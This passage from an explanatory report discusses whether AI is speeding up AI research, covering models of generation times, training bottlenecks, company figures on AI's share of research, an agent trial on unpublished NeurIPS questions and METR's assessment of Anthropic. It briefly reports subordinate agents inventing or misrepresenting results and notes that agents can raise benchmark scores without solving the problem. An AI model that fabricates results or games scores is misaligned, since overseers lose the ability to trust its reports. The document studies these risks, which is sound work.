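The laboratory with the shrinking cycle completes infinitely many generations by month 12, so even its small gains add up without limit. But about nine hours before then, its AI has only reached 11. Whether growth becomes infinite is therefore a poor guide to how fast it is beforehand.

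The generation time also has to shrink quickly enough. If the cycles take 6, 3, 2, 1.5 months and so on (six divided by the cycle's number), a laboratory completes more than 12,000 of them in five years, but capability never becomes infinite. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite if and only if the lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite time and the gains add up without limit, so even huge gains can't make up for cycles that shrink too slowly.

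The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a loop in 1985. If AI systems took over the work of doubling chip speeds, each doubling would make them twice as fast, so the next would take half as long. If the first doubling took two years, they would reach infinite speed after four. Ord finds the example instructive but unrealistic, partly because a factory can only produce a new generation of chips so quickly. He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

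### Faster than exponential, but always finite

Ord gives an equation for growth that keeps accelerating without ever becoming infinite:

*dA*/*dt* = *A* × log *A*

Here *A* is capability and *t* is time. If log *A* were a constant, this would be ordinary exponential growth. Because log *A* rises slowly as capability does, the percentage growth rate rises too, and the solution is

*A*(*t*) = *A*₀^(*e*^*t*)

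where *A*₀ is the starting value. This is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. For example, if capability starts at 10 and its number of zeros doubles every year, it reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, then 10¹⁶ after four years. Growing tenfold a year would take it only to 100,000.

Such growth could arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes slightly more when there are more colleagues to learn from. Ord concedes that smooth equations produce this growth only under narrow conditions, since duplicated work or harder ideas could easily make it slower. But when the cycle has a fixed length, any accelerating loop produces growth of this general kind.

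In the table's fixed-cycle laboratory, capability doubles about every five weeks in the fourth generation and every 17 days in the fifth. This growth is not an explosion in the strict sense, in which capability becomes infinite by a certain date. Extrapolating the doubling times to zero would wrongly predict such a date.

Gains as large as those in that example are implausible. Ord considers it more likely that each generation improves on the last by a constant factor while the time between generations falls to some minimum. Progress would start at its human-driven pace, speed up as AI shortened the cycle, and then continue at a much faster exponential rate until it approached a ceiling. If each generation were three times as capable as the last by some measure, a 12-month cycle would give a threefold gain per year and a two-month cycle a 729-fold gain. The 729-fold figure assumes that research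 also speeds up sixfold, so that two months of work achieve as much as 12 did before.

A constant tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of progress into each year. Ord warns that even this would be dangerous, because new releases could be so much more capable than the previous ones that society would have no chance to learn from the problems of intermediate systems.

### Recent generation times

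To build a new generation, researchers look for better methods and test them. The company then pre-trains a network, improves it with reinforcement learning, tests it and gives it to its own staff. They can use it to help build its successor before it is released to the public. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Anthropic also distinguishes internal access to Claude Mythos Preview from its release.

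In early 2025, training a leading model took about three months, but one to two years passed between releases, according to Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Training was therefore a fairly small part of the interval, although it overlaps with other stages because researchers keep finding improvements while a model trains. Releases have since become more frequent. Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 came less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months later.

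Companies rarely publish how long reinforcement learning and testing take, but both could become slower as AI takes on longer tasks. If each attempt takes an agent eight hours and training needs 200 consecutive rounds of attempts, the rounds take about 67 days. Running more copies of the agent allows more attempts per round but doesn't shorten the round. Similarly, testing whether an agent stays reliable over a week of continuous work takes a week. Companies can shorten both stages by running the model faster.

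The most recent dates are for three unreleased Anthropic models covered in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that the company's progress had doubled in speed. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The average gap between successive models was therefore between two weeks and two months.

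These intervals are probably shorter than a full generation, because a company can train several models at once. If each training run took three months, Model 3's began before Model 2 was finished. Model 4's would have begun in June or July, so Model 2 could have contributed to its design only at the last moment, if at all.

The loop would be shorter if the three models shared one pre-trained network and differed mainly in their reinforcement learning. Model 2 could then have helped write Model 4's training tasks, for example, but it would have improved only that part of the process. Either way, Model 4 seems to be a real advance. It scores 178.6 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 174.5 for the publicly available Claude Opus 5.5, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026).

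A higher score can't show which AI did the work, and outsiders have little other evidence. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The completion dates are good evidence that Anthropic produces better models every few months, but they don't establish that each model played a large part in building the next.

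### Ways to shorten the cycle

The most direct way to speed up training is to use better algorithms to save time instead of making the model more capable. Davidson estimates that if training took no time, software would have to double in efficiency about five times before research went twice as fast. Including training time raises this to six, because one doubling is used to halve the length of the training run. By this estimate, progress still accelerates but takes only about 20% longer to do so.

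The argument depends on companies being able to keep halving the length of a training run. Training updates the network in sequence, with each update starting from the result of the last. If a run needs a million updates and each takes at least a second, the run lasts at least about 12 days, no matter how many chips the company has. But software improvements might run out before training time reaches its minimum. At six doublings in software per halving, shortening a three-month run to about three weeks, or two halvings, requires a 4,096-fold improvement.

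Companies could also add new methods to a training run already under way. Davidson simulates a company that has just automated AI research, makes software progress about ten times faster than in early 2025, and divides its compute between looking for better methods and continually retraining its AI. The gains come slowly at first because each improvement affects only later training. After 60 days, new training is four times as effective as at the start, but the AI's total effective training has grown by only 60%.

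The table gives the time until capability becomes infinite in this simulation. The first column is the number of times software must double before research goes twice as fast, so a lower number means a stronger feedback loop.

| Doublings needed | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
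| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The delays are much longer than 20% because the simulation begins with progress already ten times faster, while training still takes as long as before. Companies have time to shorten their training runs if automation arrives gradually, but if it arrives suddenly, training is a serious obstacle, at least for the first year.

Some improvements need no new training run. Engineers, or AI agents, can rewrite an agent's instructions, give it better tools, or change the software that manages its work, and try the result within seconds or minutes. They can also make the existing model cheaper to run. Davidson left such changes out of his estimates of the delay and thinks they might allow very rapid progress. Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

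A 2023 paper by Davidson and three co-authors suggests that these gains are worth having. Most of the techniques they surveyed, some of which involved a little extra training, improved benchmark results as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a fivefold gain equals about a year and a half of progress. But for the loop to continue, each improvement would have to help the AI find more of similar size, and a one-time gain isn't enough to show that it would.

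Companies can also shorten training by building smaller models. On the same chips, a model that needs a tenth of the compute trains in nine days instead of 90, so a company can try more designs. But the smaller model may be less capable, and some improvements appear only at large scale. Recent progress makes this trade-off look more attractive. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl attribute most of the benchmark gains of 2025 to better techniques, especially reinforcement learning, rather than to larger training runs. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that expanding reinforcement learning produced a gain equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Companies still had to train those models, but they may be able to improve an existing network several times before they need to pre-train a new one.

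### Infinity as an approximation

The modellers whose equations reach infinity treat the infinite curve as an approximation that might hold for several large improvements and then fail. Davidson wrote in his note, more than a year before Ord's paper, that real AI systems would reach some other limit first. Eth and Davidson had also considered the months needed for training and concluded that companies could probably work around this delay.

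Ord accepts this defence. An exponential curve describes a growing population well until food runs short, and a curve that heads for infinity could be equally useful for a while. He also allows that some measures could actually become infinite. An infinite time horizon, for example, would mean only that an AI never failed at the kinds of task METR sets, however long they were. The AI could still lack creativity or learn more slowly than a person.

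His result matters more for predicting when the approximation will fail. Modellers usually expect acceleration to end when software approaches its limits, but if the generation time reaches its minimum first, acceleration could end while AI still has much room to improve. Progress would then continue at a fast but steady rate.

Measurements over a few months can't distinguish these outcomes. Suppose an AI's capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If the pattern continued for a year, the AI would be about 310 times as capable as at the start, but its capability would never become infinite. Ord therefore suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, with separate figures for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

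## How much AI research is now done by AI

AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic and does much of the work of running experiments at the leading AI companies, usually with people supervising. People still choose what to work on and which results to trust. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and their figures measure activity more directly than progress.

### From writing code to choosing a direction

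AI has taken over coding more than any other stage of AI research. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, compared with a few per cent before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. For this figure, Anthropic counts the lines that go into production and that its software can trace to Claude. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

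Claude can also handle vague engineering requests. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days. On the most open-ended coding tasks, its success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, though a Claude model decides which sessions count as successes.

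AI does best at experiments when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so it doesn't predict gains in real training. Engineers have usually already removed much of the waste from their company's training code. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all start from the same program.

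OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's average experimenter ran more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, although experimenters also had more computing power. It also reports that agents increasingly monitor running jobs and help researchers with technical problems. Attendance fell during 2026 at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them to work on other improvements.

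Judging what to do next in an investigation is harder. Claude Mythos Preview did better than Anthropic's researchers in 64% of 129 cases, but Anthropic had selected those cases because the researcher was about to take a detour. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge, again a Claude model, preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time. If both rates held generally, AI would make the better choice more than half the time only if researchers went wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

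People still supply most of the ideas. One Anthropic employee says that humans now have the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. Staff who work with these models now come up with far more projects and tools than the company can pursue, so people spend more of their attention choosing among them.

Very little of the text that agents produce at OpenAI is high-level planning. This is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because canceling a project takes one sentence while programming one takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide when to scale up or pause.

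### Anthropic's index and OpenAI's intern

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large pieces of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning a person gives a high-level request and supervises while AI completes most of the task.

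Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so people were still closely directing Claude on at least 64% of it. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

Anthropic's own models made these ratings from internal work records, which included Slack messages, according to Mint. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The records might also give Claude too much credit, because they contain everything it wrote but often not the conversation in which somebody thought of the project. The jump from 1% to 26% may look more sudden than the underlying change, because many tasks can move from AL3 to AL4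 at about the same time if researchers start checking on Claude a little less often.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In January, the typical member of its research organisation used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median member was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and someone at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that would be more than $150,000 for the median member and $1.75 million for the one at the 90th percentile. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but few companies would let staff use this much computing power if they thought it was achieving nothing.

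OpenAI's research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every eight-hour day of human work. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked. Running time is a poor measure of output, though, because an hour spent on a bad idea counts as much as an hour spent solving a problem.

OpenAI's data, covering about six months, show that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An intervention might correct one line or supply the main idea, so the data don't show how much the agent contributed to each success. The need for intervention is compatible with OpenAI's definition of an intern, which includes human direction. But it means that a researcher often can't hand over a day's work and come back when it is finished, as they could with an automated AI researcher.

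### Why most of the code is not most of the progress

The share of code that Claude writes doesn't show how much faster research goes. Compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a chip, have produced nearly all machine code for decades, but people don't credit them with most of the progress in software. They made programmers far more productive, but programmers still decided what to build. Claude does much more than a compiler, since it often works out the method as well.

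By Amdahl's law, if writing code takes 30% of a research project's time, AI that writes all of it instantly makes the project only about 1.4 times as fast. The speedup would be larger if quick coding also let researchers skip slow steps, for example by building a tool that finds errors before an expensive run. It would be smaller if people had to spend the saved time reading the AI's code. Anthropic has found that human code review has become a bottleneck.

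AI also changes which work people choose to do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But no one would have assigned a person to this for four years, so the clean-up was useful but did not amount to four years of progress on the company's most important problems. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects to "fraction of work done by AIs" as a measure for this reason. If staff add a lot of low-value work because AI makes it easy, AI's share rises even when the important projects go no faster.

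AI's share of the work can also understate its contribution. An agent that finds a fatal flaw in an experiment before it starts might save a week of computing time by changing one line. Counting lines, tasks or hours misses this saving because it gives every line, task or hour equal weight.

### A test on two unpublished papers

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) offer some of the missing outside evidence in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had to write its own paper, and an author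 of the original, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed it.

One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other, from a University of Toronto team, was how to detect when the data given to an AI model that makes predictions from tables has changed in character, which could make its predictions unreliable.

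The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for operating AI agents. For each question, the agent had $3,000 of credits to pay for the model, further credits for chips, its own computer and full access to the web. It could delegate work to other agents and get feedback on drafts from three outside AI reviewing tools and an AI referee that saw only the finished paper. The agents had five days, which Kirgis and colleagues extended to six. People otherwise intervened only to fix a bug in OpenClaw and to ask for more readable final drafts.

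The original authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | Changes in data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did very well at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty chip servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed 12 of their collaborators. Of the 11 who answered the question about engineering, 9 expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The agents also reported their results honestly. Subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the lead agent caught every case.

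The agents' initial ideas were also good, and both reviewers found them similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and abandoned them after weak results. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then, with more than 100 hours left, set out to show that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the inference from a few failed attempts "a huge leap".

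Neither agent made good use of criticism. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the AI referee never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A human researcher with that much time left might have started again with a different approach. The agents could have done the same, and could have launched a fresh agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

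The agents also managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their model credits, although they could check the balance at any time and had instructions to use what remained. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the original deadline, shortly after another rejection from its referee. As the days passed, they lost track of explicit instructions. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

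### What two rejections can show

Two failures are weak evidence about how often an agent would succeed. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper 30% of the time would fail twice in a row about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). The collaborators' median forecast for an acceptable paper was also 30%, so the rejections alone shouldn't have changed their minds much. The standard was also high, since NeurIPS rejects most papers by human researchers.

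The agents' logs are better evidence, because they show similar mistakes on two unrelated questions. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the data question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent also ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and contributed nothing new. It did find a real dataset whose character had changed, whereas Claude had relied mostly on artificial changes. But it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

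The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some members of the core team acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Their collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned poorly or became fixed on their first approach. The bug in OpenClaw also forced one run to restart 14 times and the other five times, and the agents lost some of their working memory at each restart. These problems don't make the papers look acceptable, but they make it less certain why the papers were bad.

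How far the result applies to AI companies depends on the kind of research they do. Kirgis and colleagues tested questions that need a new approach, and they don't know how much of the work at leading companies needs one. If most progress comes from improving measurable scores, as Patel and Clark believe, the agents' engineering skills matter more than their failure to write a NeurIPS paper.

Newer models might do better. Opus 4.8 was not Anthropic's strongest model when Kirgis and colleagues ran the test, and Anthropic had deliberately limited the stronger Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research. Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. In trial runs, Opus 4.8 produced noticeably worse papers when it could not reason at length before acting, so better reasoning seems to help. Simple software could also enforce page limits and keep an agent working until its time runs out.

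Poor judgement about when to abandon an approach may be harder to fix. When Kirgis and colleagues asked Fable 5 to redesign the agents' instructions in light of the trial runs, it made sweeping changes based on a single example and did not solve the underlying problems. On the other hand, an AI referee that can recognise bad research could help to train a better researcher, because training could reward papers the referee rated highly. Nobody knows whether this referee can tell bad research from good, since it saw only bad papers and may reject everything. As recently as November, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

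### Automated alignment researchers

Agents have done much better in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, when a score measures their progress. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's score and the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the two scores were 60 and 80, for example, closing half the gap would mean reaching 70. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97%. But people chose the problem and the scoring system, and the agents' method didn't work as well on production-scale models.

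*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reports a test in which AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), by giving a model further training. The agents proposed the training methods and data, and public benchmarks measured the results. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

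Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to design methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best ones. Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point didn't improve their results.

The comparison favors the agents in two ways. The researchers had to propose a method in one shot, whereas people normally try something, look at the score and revise it. The agents' best methods were also selected from many attempts. Suppose each attempt, by a person or an agent, has a one in ten chance of producing an excellent method. A single attempt will probably fail, but 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one excellent method. Being able to make many attempts cheaply is a real advantage of AI, and a company would use it in the same way. The result therefore supports the claim that agents can beat a day of expert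 work on a measurable problem. It doesn't show that an agent has better ideas than an expert, or that it would beat a human team with several months and the same computing power.

Agents can also improve a score without solving the underlying problem. The tests on new benchmarks and larger models make this less likely here, but many alignment questions have no reliable benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on such questions could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI notice. A company that relied on AI to check whether its next model was safe would be in more danger from a paper with a hidden mistake than from papers like those in the NeurIPS test, which experts could see at once were bad.

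### Why self-reported uplift is unreliable

The easiest way for a company to estimate how much AI speeds up its research is to ask its staff. In a March 2026 poll, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams compared their output with Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without AI, and the median answer was a fourfold increase. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

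METR's best-known evidence is a 2025 randomised trial in which sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the developers were using tools from early 2025, but their misjudgement may still be relevant. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but their actual speed was 0.84 times what it would have been without AI, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their fourfold speed-up would really be about 2.7-fold, which is still substantial. No one knows whether they make such an error,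 since they use much better tools and have had more practice.

People can misjudge their speed because they never see how long the same task would have taken without AI. Waiting for an agent may also feel quicker than writing code by hand because it takes less effort. People who now do tasks they would have skipped can easily count all the extra output as a gain. Anthropic tried to avoid this last problem by asking only about the kinds of projects that respondents would have worked on anyway.

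METR (2026) criticised another staff survey, which Anthropic had used in a February 2026 report on the risks of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and their lack of detail. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

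METR repeated its trial with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI, and new recruits needed 4% less, although neither result was precise enough to rule out no effect. The AI Futures Project used these figures for the range of 1.04 to 1.2 that it compared with Anthropic's survey. They are probably too low, because the trial missed developers who refused to work without AI and tasks that other developers withheld because they especially wanted to use AI for them.

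This problem gets worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it. A company could instead randomly give some teams its newest model and others the previous one. Researchers would have less reason to refuse, and the company would learn how much each improvement in its AI speeds up research. Cunningham and colleagues had to guess this number when they estimated the strength of the feedback loop.

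## Whether AI progress has already sped up

Anthropic's AI models have probably been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and AI is probably the main reason. The best evidence for both claims is an assessment METR published on 5 November 2026, but most of the data behind it remain secret. An intelligence explosion would require the speed-up itself to grow, and the evidence on whether it is growing is much weaker.

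A company can make faster progress for reasons other than AI assistance, such as buying more chips or hiring more people, and a pace that has doubled will not necessarily keep rising.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz, who quotes their report at length, says the data they saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of efficiency gains in pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and forecasts of a future model's results. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information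 it considered too sensitive.

METR judged from everything it saw that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's main public measurement comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

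METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had removed evidence and which conclusions depended on it. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. METR says the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

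Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report.

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news that a company's research is speeding up. That could have affected which evidence Anthropic released, but McCandlish says METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions.

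### What the benchmark estimate depends on

METR calculated the estimate of 1.9 by dividing the points Anthropic gained per month after October 2025 by the points it gained per month before. Each rate is based on only a modest number of models, so the estimate is sensitive to the method.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) |
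| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without its newest unreleased models | 1.7 |

The low end of the third row would mean almost no speed-up. The estimated speed-up depends as much on the slope before October 2025 as on the slope after it. According to Infobae, METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the measured one, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

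The estimate of 1.7 comes from the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document Anthropic published with that model. METR's figure is higher because METR added newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Including them makes sense for measuring how fast the company is moving, but it could exaggerate the speed-up if an analyst dated old models by their release and new ones by the end of training. If those events were two months apart, 14 months of steady progress would appear to have taken 12, a speed-up of 1.17. A mismatch of that size couldn't explain most of METR's result.

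The drop to 1.4 when other developers are included may mean that Anthropic was partly catching up. Suppose the best model in the world scores 100 and Anthropic's best scores 95, and a year later Anthropic leads with 120. Anthropic has gained 25 points, but the best score has risen by only 20. If both used to rise by 12 points a year, Anthropic's progress is now 2.1 times as fast as before and the world's is 1.7 times as fast. The 1.4 figure could also be too low for the industry as a whole, because METR had scores for Anthropic's unreleased models but presumably not for its rivals'.

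The index also leaves out much of what researchers do. In Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR cautions that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Reinforcement learning works best on these tasks, so one would expect the fastest gains there. A doubling on them could coincide with much slower improvement at choosing research directions.

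### The steadier public trend

Public data show much less change. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score in the world grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, but the rate has been fairly steady since, at about 14 points a year in data up to 1 September 2026. The increase from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 167 in September 2026 is about 16 points a year.

If METR's figure of 1.4 applied to this index, the best score would have risen by about 20 points a year. The difference of four points is about the same as the lead of Anthropic's unreleased Model 4, which scores 4.1 points more than Claude Opus 5.5 on the company's own version of the index. The steady public trend is therefore weak evidence against a modest speed-up in the industry, but better evidence against a doubling across all companies, unless the others also have much stronger unreleased models.

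The difference between one company's trend and the industry's had already caused confusion in the spring. In his May review of the evidence, Todd noted that Claude Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index but was on trend on Epoch AI's. He guessed that Anthropic's index included more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's gave more weight to the hardest mathematics. A commenter replied that both claims used the same scores. Ramez Naam had converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. Mythos was far ahead of Anthropic's own trend but not ahead of the trend across all companies.

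Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* dates from September, two months before METR's assessment, so he could not use its scores for unreleased models. He also reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which is a more serious challenge because such tasks are closer to an automated researcher's job than most benchmarks. His reading doesn't contradict METR's finding that AI *assistance* speeds up Anthropic's research, but it is a reason to doubt that AI will soon do such research alone.

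Another way to measure AI progress is to count discoveries. In an August note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had made them more frequent. Such counts avoid the problem that AI companies train their models for tasks like those in benchmarks. But they reflect what people do with AI as well as how fast AI improves. A company can prove many theorems by setting thousands of agents to work on old conjectures, without building its next model any sooner. Cunningham and Rush also published their note before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so their data don't include the most striking results in mathematics.

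Revenue growth can mislead much as a company's benchmark scores can. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth would have sped up even if each company had kept growing at its usual rate. Anthropic's own growth did speed up in the first quarter, to an annualised rate of 81-fold, but Todd doubted that it could get enough computing power to keep growing that fast.

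He also noticed that the price of computing power had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling about 30% a year. Prices would be expected to rise if each chip could suddenly do more valuable work, but a rush of customers for coding agents would have the same effect even if AI research were no faster.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Progress has sped up before without much help from AI. For example, time horizons began to grow faster in 2024, which *METR Time Horizons* attributes to reinforcement learning. The same explanation could in principle apply to Anthropic's recent gains, so METR tried to work out how much of those gains came from computing power, data and better algorithms.

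METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's training compute may still have added to progress at the same rate as before, but not at a faster one. In May, Todd thought the two most plausible explanations for Mythos were that it came from an unusually large training run or that it was a fluke. METR's conclusion undermines the first. The second has also become less likely because, as Mowshowitz argues, Anthropic's later unreleased models make it hard to describe Mythos as a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend.

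METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution. METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar distinction in its August risk report. The company was fairly confident that something other than AI caused the speed-up of 2025, but believed that its models had since been a key factor in keeping progress fast.

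This history is plausible. A single advance, such as a large expansion of reinforcement learning, would normally speed up progress only for a while. AI assistance could have arrived in time to keep progress fast as that effect faded.

However, outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for it are among the redacted material. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version. The published reasons are that faster growth in compute wasn't responsible and that interviews and staff surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace. Both are also consistent with a smaller contribution from AI.

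Todd also mentioned that models might be learning general skills, such as planning and correcting their own mistakes, that help with many long tasks at once. Scores would then rise faster even if researchers were finding improvements at the same rate as before. This possibility is harder to exclude. METR's data on algorithmic efficiency may bear on it, but they aren't public.

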